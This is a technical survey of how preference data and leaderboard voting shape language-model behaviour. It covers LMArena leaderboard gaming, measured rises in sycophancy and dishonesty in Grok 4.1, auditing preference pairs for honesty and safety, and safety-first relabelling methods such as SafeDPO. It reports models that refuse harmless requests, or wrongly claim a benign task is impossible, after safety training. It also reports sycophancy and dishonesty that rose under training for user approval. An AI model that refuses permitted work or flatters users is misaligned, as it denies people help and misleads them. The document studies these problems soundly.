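Developers can also aim for public approval deliberately. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena that differed from the one it released. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Meta had advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" in its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes. The released version later placed 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

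LMArena published the prompts, answers and votes from more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. This doesn't show that they were less honest or less safe than the released model's. A researcher could use the published data to rate both answers in each contest for accuracy and count how often the less accurate one won.

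Some of the advantage may have come from selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. LMArena let some developers do this and publish only the scores they liked. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. Selection can also favour a variant that really is different, such as one more ready to agree with users, even without any training on votes.

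Singh and colleagues also raised the share of LMArena data in their model's training mix from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from LMArena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows how much a developer can gain on this kind of test, but not how the training affected honesty. Most of the study's lead researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on LMArena, and they disclose this in the paper.

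#### Grok 4.1

xAI published measures of both popularity and honesty for Grok 4.1. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to improve the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, with other AI models judging the answers. In blind comparisons on live traffic, users preferred Grok 4.1 to its predecessor 64.78% of the time. The table combines Grok 4.1's LMArena ranking with results from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). "Thinking" means the model reasons before it answers.

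| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena rank | 33rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Sycophancy rate | 7% | 19% | 23% |
| Dishonesty rate on MASK | 43% | 49% | 46% |

The sycophancy rate, which measures how often the model adopts a user's tentative wrong answer, roughly tripled. The rise in dishonesty is less certain. With 1,000 questions in MASK, a difference of up to about 4 points could be due to chance, including the 3-point rise for the non-thinking version.

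This is the pattern one would expect if training for approval had made the models somewhat less honest, but xAI does not say what caused either rise. The company tested the models with its production system prompt, and a change to that prompt could have contributed. xAI also states that it trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and less sycophantic, and that this worked. That can be true if the rates would have risen even more without this training. However, xAI reports that the non-thinking model made fewer factual errors when it answered questions with web search.

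The figures also depend heavily on the test. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from 2026, reports a dishonesty rate of 1.90% and a sycophancy rate of 0.04%. The newer version of MASK no longer counts a false statement as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role, and the sycophancy test is internal. The drop since Grok 4.1 therefore doesn't show that the models improved by that much, and some of the lies counted in 2025 may have been role-play.

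### What developers say they check

Since the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI has described several checks for dishonest or unsafe behaviour. For GPT-5, it scored the model's answers for sycophancy on prompts like those of real users, and used the score as a reward in training. This adds a separate training signal against sycophancy, much like the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, but it doesn't remove pairs that favour sycophantic answers from the other training data.

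Later checks use ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in a sample of these conversations and labelled the results automatically. From a similar test of GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of its answers would comply with the harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 answers. OpenAI ran the same kind of test for deception.

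These tests can detect a problem before launch, whatever its cause, but they measure the finished model's answers, so they can't link a fault to particular training pairs. Developers may also check their preference pairs for honesty and safety without publishing the results.

OpenAI has published one detailed audit of a reward signal, although it concerned a harmless habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

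To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. This comparison is similar to the mean gap in the theory of sycophancy, but for mentioning a goblin instead of agreeing with the user.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblin mentions also rose without them, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's own answers then became training examples, which reinforced the habit. A cluster of contradicting pairs on one subject could presumably affect other subjects in the same way. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause.

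A developer could run the same comparison for honesty by sorting the answers to each prompt into those with and without a false claim, then checking which group gets higher rewards. The sorting would be much harder than it is for goblins, because a text search can find every mention of a goblin but not every false claim.

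## Whether checking each value separately catches the problem

In a per-value audit, a developer judges both answers in each pair on one value, such as honesty or safety, to find pairs where the chosen answer is worse. Some of those judgements will be wrong. Because such pairs are often a small share of a dataset, even a good judge can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

### The steps of an audit

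There seems to be no standard procedure, but the audits described so far suggest one:

1. Name the critical values. "Honesty" is too broad to test, so the developer needs something narrower, such as "doesn't present a guess as a fact".
2. Write a test for each value. For faithfulness, a rater could list the claims in a summary and look for each one in the source.
3. Have one rater apply the test to both answers, in random order and without seeing the overall label, which may have biased the judge that Huang and colleagues used.
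4. Subtract the rejected answer's rating from the chosen answer's, and flag the pair if the result is negative.
5. Have someone else review the flagged pairs, along with a random sample of the others to see what the first rater missed.
6. Keep, drop, flip or rewrite each flagged pair.

In the flood-barrier example, the rater can't find the budget claim in the report, scores summary A 3 and summary B 5 for faithfulness, and flags the pair. Dropping the pair loses what a model could learn from it about lively writing. Flipping it rewards B's dullness as well as its faithfulness. The best option here is to delete the invented sentence from A, which then scores 5 on everything and should be the chosen answer. Rewriting only works when an editor can separate the fault from the rest of the answer, which is rarely possible with instructions for a crime. Keeping the pair makes sense if the reviewer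 decides the first rater was wrong.

### More false alarms than real finds

Suppose 400 of 10,000 pairs are contradicting, the same 4.0% rate as for harmlessness in MOOVE. Suppose also that a judge finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting pairs | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Other pairs | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

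Only 40% of the flags are correct. The judge is rarely wrong about a pair, but it has 24 times as many chances to raise a false alarm as to find a contradiction.

A developer who reports the 8% of flagged pairs as the contradiction rate will therefore double the true figure. There is a standard correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (8 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 4%. But the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 3% instead of 5%, the same 800 flags imply that 6.5% of the pairs are contradicting, and if it is 7%, only 1.4% are.

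The false alarms also affect whether the developer should drop the flagged pairs or flip their labels. Dropping all 800 leaves 80 contradictions among 9,200 pairs, or 0.9%. Flipping them corrects 320 pairs but reverses 480 labels that were fine. In MOOVE, the chosen answer was more harmless in about 56% of the pairs without a contradiction, and the two answers were equally harmless in the rest. If the false alarms follow that split, flipping creates about 270 new contradictions. With the 80 that the judge missed, the dataset then has about 350, only 50 fewer than it started with. The other 210 wrong flips reverse a preference between two equally harmless answers.

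An audit works better when the developer knows where to look. Suppose 300 of the 400 contradictions occur among 1,000 pairs on one subject. Running the same judge on only those pairs would find 240 of them and raise 35 false alarms, so 87% of the flags would be correct. Movva and colleagues targeted such a cluster by reversing 1,000 LMArena votes that had gone against refusals.

The number of contradictions the judge missed is much harder to estimate. A reviewer who reads 500 of the 9,200 unflagged pairs should expect to find about four. Finding four would be consistent with anything from about 20 to 190 missed contradictions in the whole dataset.

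### Adding a second judge

A second judge can remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first judge's. Suppose it has the same error rates and the developer acts only on pairs that both judges flag. They both flag 256 of the contradictions (64%) and 24 of the other pairs (0.25%). This makes 91% of the flags correct, but the audit misses 144 contradictions instead of 80. If the developer acts when either judge flags a pair, the audit finds 384 contradictions but raises 936 false alarms.

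LLM judges don't make independent mistakes, however. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had LLM judges pick the better of two answers and measured the correlation between each two judges' errors. The average was 0.21 in their main group of ten judges (five small open models, each with two prompts). For three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, it was 0.60 on answer pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF.

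If two judges each wrongly flag a share p of pairs and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both wrongly flag is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

With p = 0.05, this is 0.25% if the judges are independent and 3.1% if ρ = 0.60. Replacing p with the detection rate of 0.8 gives the share of contradictions that both judges find.

| Second judge | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
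|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 480 | 40% |
| Independent errors | 256 | 24 | 91% |
| Correlation of 0.07 | 260 | 56 | 82% |
| Correlation of 0.21 | 269 | 120 | 69% |
| Correlation of 0.60 | 294 | 298 | 50% |

At a correlation of 0.60, a second judge barely helps. The table assumes the correlation is the same for contradicting pairs as for other pairs, which nobody has checked.

The 0.07 is the average correlation that Hossain and colleagues found between a leading model and a small open one on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known better answers. A weaker model can therefore be a useful second judge because it makes different mistakes, although its error rates will be higher than those assumed in the table. Using the same model twice is less useful, since two copies that differed only in their random training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39.

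More judges don't solve the problem either. The researchers estimate how many independent judges would carry the same information as n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and the three leading models are worth about 1.4. On PKU-SafeRLHF, those three models averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote was 68% accurate. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, because judges who all answer a mislabelled pair correctly are all counted as wrong. When the researchers added label errors, the correlation among their ten weaker judges hardly changed, but mislabelled pairs would make up a larger share of an accurate judge's apparent errors.

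*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same problem on a task close to checking faithfulness: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models from seven families were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagree on many of the items, so some of these errors are debatable.

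Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the judges' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted labels. A random set of 100 pairs would contain only about four contradictions, which is too few for an audit. A developer could instead add invented sentences to faithful summaries and count how many each judge finds, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

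### Labels with a recorded reason

When a judge only labels one answer as better, an auditor can't tell which part of its reasoning went wrong. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* tests Symbolic Preference Labeling, a method that stores the steps behind each label.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, first records the topic of the prompt and answers five yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it asks for step-by-step instructions. It also answers four questions about each response, such as whether it refuses. Eight fixed rules then turn these attributes into a verdict on each response. From best to worst, the verdicts are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict becomes the chosen one.

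For example, if a prompt on a sensitive topic asks how to do something, a refusal is justified and a substantive answer is harmful compliance, so the refusal is the chosen response. If two responses get the same verdict, or no rule applies to one of them, the pair gets no label.

The researchers used a program to prove that no two rules can give the same response different verdicts. They also rebuilt all 465 labels in their training data from the stored attributes, without rerunning the language model.

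But a label that anyone can recompute may still be wrong. If the model wrongly records that the report supports the budget sentence in summary A, a rule that puts faithfulness first will choose A every time. The researchers compared the model's attributes with the majority view of six people on 200 prompts. The model labeled 43 prompts as requests for step-by-step instructions when most people did not, but it missed none of the requests that most people identified. On a sensitive topic, a false label of this kind can make a needless refusal look justified. The rules can also be wrong, because they count any substantive answer to a how-to request on a sensitive topic as harmful, even one that offers a safe alternative.

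The labels also depend on which model fills in the attributes. When GLM-4.5-Air described the prompts instead, 46 of the 465 labels reversed and 10 disappeared. With Mistral Large, 40 reversed and 29 disappeared. These changes don't show which model was right.

#### Where the labelling failed

On eight of the 200 prompts, the model refused or gave advice about getting help instead of recording the attributes. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, so the model failed on 36% of those and none of the rest, which is not apparent from the overall success rate of 96%. The model did not fail this way on any of the prompts behind the training pairs, but an auditor who treats a missing rating as "no problem found" could pass some of the most dangerous pairs unchecked.

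#### Refusals before and after training

The researchers then used DPO to train Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, on the 465 pairs. They also trained a control on the same pairs with an earlier set of labels, which had the chosen and rejected answers swapped in 65 pairs. The results after training are averages over five runs.

| | Refuses harmless requests | Refuses toxic requests |
|---|---|---|
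| Before training | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| After training on the new labels | 40.82% | 84.98% |
| After training on the earlier labels | 43.81% | 84.74% |

The harmless requests resemble unsafe ones. Training on the new labels reduced needless refusals by 4.4 percentage points and refusals of toxic requests by 1.1 points. Some reduction in refusals is unsurprising, because in 373 of the 465 pairs the chosen answer is helpful and the rejected one is an unjustified refusal.

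The comparison with the control is more informative because the prompts and responses were the same. Changing 65 labels lowered needless refusals by 3 points and had no detectable effect on refusals of toxic requests. For the earlier labels, the model had described the prompt separately for each response. In 291 of the 481 candidate pairs, it described the same prompt differently depending on the response. An auditor can avoid this by having the rater describe the prompt once, before seeing any responses.

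The experiment shows that the new labels changed the model's behaviour, but not that they were more accurate. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help" near the start of a response, so they didn't measure whether the other responses were safe or useful.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Human ratings can be unstable too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. Three pairs of prompts in the dataset ask for the same thing in different words. A person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

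The researchers also compared more and less consistent annotators across the dataset, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgement of whether the prompt was harmful.

The 18.6% figure may be too high. The appendix describes a simulation that used five annotators per prompt. Compared with the results from all annotators, the result changed for 17 prompts when the five came from the consistent half and for 11 when they came from the inconsistent half. If the 18.6% combines both counts, removing the inconsistent annotators changed the result for only about 11% of prompts.

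The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across a random selection of prompts. Someone who gives every self-harm prompt a 95 counts as more consistent than someone who carefully separates a question about warning signs from a request for methods. The stricter ratings of the "consistent" group may therefore partly reflect blanket judgements about a topic.

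In an audit of pairs, a rater who is equally lenient towards both answers does no harm, because the leniency cancels when the auditor subtracts one rating from the other. Leniency does matter if different people rate the two answers, or if the auditor uses an absolute threshold for safety. Inconsistent ratings are a problem in every design.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5–8% of the items twice, with at least 20 others in between, to check whether their answers are consistent. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

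### Ratings that contradict choices

An audit usually compares a choice between answers (the overall label) with scores (the value ratings). Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether choices and scores agree when both concern overall quality. Annotators and GPT-3.5 each scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and separately compared the same answers in pairs.

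| Scores and direct choice | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The paper's headline finding is that the two methods disagree about 60% of the time, but most of those disagreements involve ties. Even when people's scores and choices both produced a winner, the winners were opposite 34% of the time.

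No conflict between values can explain these reversals, because annotators judged the same thing under both methods. An auditor who treated the scores as value ratings would find a contradiction rate of about 14%, more than three times the rate for harmlessness in MOOVE. The real effect on an audit may be smaller, because all the answers came from one small model and were often close in quality. Ordinary disagreement between annotators also probably accounts for some of the reversals. In MOOVE, the same clinician chose and scored the answers, which should make such contradictions rarer.

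An auditor can measure this background rate by also collecting scores for overall quality and counting how often they contradict the overall label. If honesty scores contradict the label no more often than that, the contradictions may be just noise.

### Problems that produce no flag

If every rater misses the invented sentence in summary A, both summaries get the same faithfulness rating and the audit records a tie. Adding raters helps only if one of them notices the sentence. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so no way of combining their votes could have corrected those errors. Raters also can't detect some dishonesty from the text, because they can't see what the model believes.

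An audit also covers only the values on its list. A check for honesty and safety wouldn't have flagged OpenAI's goblins, or answers that bring up sustainability for no reason. Movva and colleagues' method can find such patterns without a list, so it makes sense to run it before choosing the values to audit.

Even a perfect audit would leave some harmful data in place, such as the pairs of refusals that made Razin and colleagues' models refuse less often.

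### Does cleaning the data improve the model?

The broadest test so far concerns overall labels, not separate values. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data by training models on the cleaned data. In the most successful method, six public reward models voted on each pair, and the researchers removed the pair if more than half of the models preferred the rejected answer. They also tried swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs instead of removing them, and using GPT-4o as a single judge.

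The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the answers of Llama 3 8B after DPO training.

| | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Six models vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Six models vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

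Removing pairs worked better than flipping them every time, as expected from the error-rate example. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping halved the score. The researchers read 50 of the flagged pairs from HelpSteer2. Many had vague or empty prompts, which flipping can't fix, and some of the labels were already correct.

Across five starting models and four datasets, removing the pairs that the six models voted against raised the score in 15 of 20 cases. The other five cases were all on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

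Some of the improvement may have little to do with wrong labels. Another method kept only the 6,000 most complex prompts, without using the labels, and still raised the score to 6.72 on HH-RLHF and 7.03 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The reward model that scored the results may also rate answers similarly to the six that cleaned the data. Yeh and Li note that they couldn't measure how many bad pairs each method found or how many good ones it removed, because nobody knows the correct labels.

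There is less evidence for checking each value separately. Movva and colleagues tested the effect of their reversed LMArena votes on a reward model but not on a chatbot. The 65 changed labels in the Gemma experiment did affect a chatbot, but the experiment measured only its refusals. No published experiment seems to have shown that removing the pairs raters flagged as dishonest or unfaithful makes a model more honest or faithful than removing the same number of random pairs.

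Anyone who runs that experiment should score the results in more than one way, because the scoring method can change which model does better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices between answers, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared answers directly, the choice-trained model's picks beat a reference model's answers 45.1% of the time, and the score-trained model's picks did so 39.2% of the time. When people scored answers one at a time, the score-trained model's picks did slightly better.

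## Relabelling pairs so that a critical value comes first

Reviewing flagged pairs one at a time is slow. A developer who already has value ratings can instead apply a fixed rule to the whole dataset that never lets the answer that is worse on a critical value be the chosen one, however good it is otherwise. Elhassan and colleagues applied such a rule to clinicians' votes to rank models, while the methods below use one to train models.

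### Noncompensatory rules in decision theory

Under a strict definition that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn gave in 1976, preferences are noncompensatory if the winner depends only on which criteria each option is better on, not on how much better it is. Meeting this definition doesn't by itself protect any particular value. Choosing whichever option wins on most criteria meets it, but would select summary A, which beats B on helpfulness and clarity and loses only on faithfulness. To protect a critical value, a rule has to rank it above the others or let a loss on it block an overall win.

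Lexicographic order ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. It compares two options on the most important value and moves to the next value only if they tie. With faithfulness first, B wins by 5 to 3, regardless of the helpfulness and clarity scores.

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky studied a version with a threshold, the lexicographic semiorder, which treats small differences as ties. If a one-point difference in faithfulness counts as a tie, B still wins because it leads by two. If a two-point difference also counts as a tie, A wins on helpfulness.

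Tversky showed that such a rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose summary D scores 4 for both faithfulness and helpfulness, and the threshold is one point. D beats B on helpfulness (4 to 3) and A beats D on helpfulness (5 to 4), but B beats A on faithfulness. No set of scores can reproduce these results. A Bradley–Terry model trained equally often on all three pairs would give the three summaries the same score. If the dataset contained only the two pairs decided on helpfulness, the model would rank A, the least faithful summary, highest.

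ELECTRE, a family of methods that Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, uses a veto instead. One option "outranks" another if enough of the criteria favour it and it isn't too far behind on any of them. Suppose the three values have equal weight, an option needs 60% of the weight to outrank another, and trailing by two points on faithfulness triggers a veto. A is better on two of the values, which gives it 67% of the weight, but the veto blocks it. B has only 33%, so it doesn't outrank A either, and the pair gets no label. If A was the chosen summary, the veto would drop this pair, whereas lexicographic order would flip it.

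### How SafeDPO changes the labels

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas. It starts with pairs labelled for helpfulness, plus a yes-or-no safety label for each answer.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What happens to the pair | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Kept | No |
| Safe | Unsafe | Kept | Yes |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swapped | Yes |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Dropped | – |

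When at least one answer is safe, this relabelling ranks the answers lexicographically, by safety first and then by helpfulness. When neither is safe, it rejects both, so the model never learns to prefer one harmful answer to a worse one.

Going by the PiKacHHU counts, such a rule would swap 0.3% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF and drop 81.9%. Kim and colleagues trained on about 27,000 pairs from a smaller release of PKU-SafeRLHF and started from its helpfulness choices, so they probably swapped a much larger share of them.

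The safety margin Δ changes the loss for pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer:

L = −log σ(u − Δ)

Here u is the quantity inside the ordinary DPO loss. It starts at 0 and grows as the model comes to favour the chosen answer. The strength of each update is proportional to σ(Δ − u). Without a margin, this factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 by the time u reaches 2. With Δ = 10, the setting in the main experiments, it starts at almost 1 and is still 0.5 when u reaches 10. Since β is 0.1, the ratio of the safe answer's probability to the unsafe answer's has by then grown by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so in practice the updates hardly ever weaken.

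#### The proof and what it assumes

Kim and colleagues want the most helpful model that never gives an unsafe answer, so they set the reward of every unsafe answer to minus infinity and leave the other rewards unchanged. In the best solution, unsafe answers have zero probability and safe ones keep their ranking by helpfulness. A safe answer is always preferred to an unsafe one under these rewards, which justifies swapping the labels when the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. They leave out pairs in which both answers are unsafe, because both should have zero probability.

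The proof assumes that the starting model gives safe answers at least some minimum probability on every prompt, which is a mild condition because a refusal counts as safe. It also assumes that helpfulness rewards stay within fixed limits. Two further conditions are harder to meet, namely that the safety labels are correct and that the model is the best possible one. Training never quite reaches that model, because the loss on a safe-over-unsafe pair keeps falling as the gap widens. Kim and colleagues also prove that the margin leaves the best solution unchanged, but this result too applies only to the end point of training.

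*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same loss from a finite penalty, by subtracting a constant C from the reward of each unsafe answer. A finite penalty is still compensatory, because a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh it. Swapping the labels has the same effect as a penalty too large for any gain to offset, without putting a huge number into the loss.

A moderate C can then stay in the loss as the margin. In tests on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, Nguyen and colleagues got the best balance at C = 30, and results got worse from 40 upwards. Kim and colleagues likewise found that a margin of 50 made their model less helpful. They argue that a very large margin makes training constantly suppress the rejected text, which can damage a model's writing in general.

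#### Results on safety and helpfulness

The table compares methods applied to the same 7-billion-parameter model. A separate cost model classified the answers to the test prompts as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness scale sets the starting model at 0 and DPO on helpfulness labels at 10. The last two columns come from XSTest, which has 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones that resemble them.

| Method | Safe answers | Helpfulness | Safe answers, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSTest |
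|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 37.6% | 10.0 | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 75.7% | 0.5 | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| DPO without unsafe chosen answers | 49.8% | 9.1 | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 4.2 | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 4.6 | 100% | 12.4% |

The method in the third row removes every pair with an unsafe chosen answer, including the ones SafeDPO would swap, and the model still gives safe answers only half the time. Adding a margin of 10 raised the share of safe answers to 62%. The remaining difference is that SafeDPO also trains on the swapped pairs, so they account for most of the gain in safety.

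Yeh and Li got better results from removing flagged pairs than from flipping them, but their flags were only guesses about which answer was better overall. A safety label gives the developer a specific reason to think the swapped order is correct.

The helpfulness scores are harder to interpret, because many of the test prompts ask for something harmful. Five people judged answers to 100 of these prompts. They rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 43% of the starting model's, but only 49.9% helpful, compared with 86.8%. Their instructions were to count a harmful answer as helpful if it did what the user asked. GPT-4 instead scored harmful answers as unhelpful, giving a list of scams 1 out of 10 for helpfulness and a suggestion to earn money legally 8. Neither measure is much use for judging how the model handles ordinary requests.

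On XSTest, SafeDPO refused, at least in part, 31 of the 250 harmless requests, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. Its main practical advantage over Safe RLHF is simplicity, and it trains about 25 times faster.

### Two other ways to put safety first

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) includes a simpler rule, DPO-safe-first, as a baseline. The chosen answer is the more helpful one if both answers are safe, and the less harmful one otherwise. Unlike SafeDPO, the rule keeps pairs in which both answers are unsafe. It also has no margin.

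DPO-safe-first worked much less well. On Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged −0.4 for harmlessness, while Safe RLHF averaged 5.4. These scores came from the cost model that Kim and colleagues also used, where a score below zero is on the unsafe side. In Kim and colleagues' own tests, SafeDPO scored 6.0 and Safe RLHF 3.6. The two papers used different starting models and test prompts, so the reason for the difference isn't certain. The missing margin is a plausible reason, since adding one to DPO on harmlessness labels raised its share of safe answers from 77% to 94%. Training on pairs of unsafe answers may also have lowered the score.

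Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, replace each pair's label with a numerical target for how far the model should favour the more helpful answer. They base the target on a ranking that puts helpful safe answers first, then unhelpful safe ones, then unhelpful harmful ones. Helpful harmful answers come last because detailed instructions for a crime do the most harm.

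| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

A negative target means the model should favour the less helpful answer. The loss is the squared distance from a multiple of the target, so it stops changing the model once the model reaches that multiple.

Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on a mixture of helpfulness and safety data. With ordinary DPO, 39.7% of the model's answers to provocative prompts were harmless. Their method reached 95.2% with only slightly lower helpfulness. But IPO, a variant of DPO that also uses a squared loss but has no special targets, reached 89.8% on the same mixture with almost the same helpfulness. Most of the improvement over DPO may therefore have come from the squared loss.

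Liang and colleagues got a much worse result from this method. Of the five methods they compared, it had the lowest harmlessness scores on all three starting models. They trained it with different data, and no comparison of the two set-ups explains the gap.

### Refusals and answer quality on eight models

Developers also need to know how relabelling affects answers unrelated to safety. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, tested this on eight open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They trained each one on PKU-SafeRLHF with DPO, SafeDPO and their own method, Suan. The table gives averages over the eight models. The first column covers four sets of harmful requests, and the last covers three tests of ordinary instructions, where an LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5.

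| | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.0 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.7 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.7 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.2 |

Models trained with DPO or SafeDPO became very safe, but they refused many harmless requests and wrote worse answers. When a user asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, the DPO model refused and the SafeDPO model said it wasn't possible.

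DPO on helpfulness labels made Kim and colleagues' model less safe, but plain DPO did well on safety in Cherednichenko and Klypa's comparison. This is probably because Cherednichenko and Klypa used the safety labels to build the "plain" pairs, with a safe answer as chosen and an unsafe one as rejected. If so, both methods they compared put safety first, and the table can't show how relabelling compares with leaving the labels unchanged.

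SafeDPO's quality score also looks more like a training failure than a consistent trade-off between quality and safety. On MT-Bench, one of the three quality tests, Gemma 2 fell from 4.09 to 1.71, while Falcon 3 and Qwen 3 lost less than 0.11 (though both fell sharply on the harder ArenaHard). Gemma 2 also dropped from 64% to 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A model that can no longer write well will also fail to give useful help with a crime, so some of SafeDPO's low rate of unsafe answers may come from Gemma 2's collapse.

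The training set-up may have contributed. Cherednichenko and Klypa used a learning rate 200 times that of Kim and colleagues. They trained only a small set of added weights, for which higher rates are normal, but a margin that suits one set-up may be too strong for another. They also used three of the tests in the table to choose Suan's settings, but took the other methods' settings from the original papers.

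Still, Suan shows that safety labels don't inevitably cause over-refusal. It apparently uses the same pairs as plain DPO but reduces its updates sooner once the model ranks a pair correctly, and it separately penalises any change in the probability of either answer. Over-refusal was far lower than with DPO, but the model gave about twice as many unsafe answers. The researchers also found that the chosen answers lost probability under both DPO and SafeDPO, so relabelling doesn't prevent likelihood displacement.

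### Objections to putting one value first

#### Continuous scores

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that a single numerical score can't represent a lexicographic order over two continuous scales. Suppose faithfulness and helpfulness can each take any value from 0 to 1, and faithfulness comes first. At every level of faithfulness, the most helpful answer needs a higher score than the least helpful one, so each level takes up its own stretch of the number line. The stretches can't overlap, because a more faithful answer must always score higher. Each stretch contains at least one fraction, but there are more levels of faithfulness than there are fractions, so the levels can't all have separate stretches.

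A reward model produces a single number, but that number can still put the critical value first in SafeDPO, whose safety scale has only two levels. It can also do so for ratings from 1 to 5, where a large enough weight on the critical value reproduces the order exactly.

If a model rates safety in decimals, two answers will almost never tie, so helpfulness will almost never count, and a difference of 0.01 that is pure noise will decide the label. Ignoring differences below a threshold would fix this but can produce circles like the one with summaries A, B and D. Rounding the scores to a few levels avoids circles, but two nearly identical answers can then fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

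#### Wrong safety labels

Under a weighted sum, a mistake in one rating can be outvoted by the others. Under SafeDPO, a wrong safety label decides the pair.

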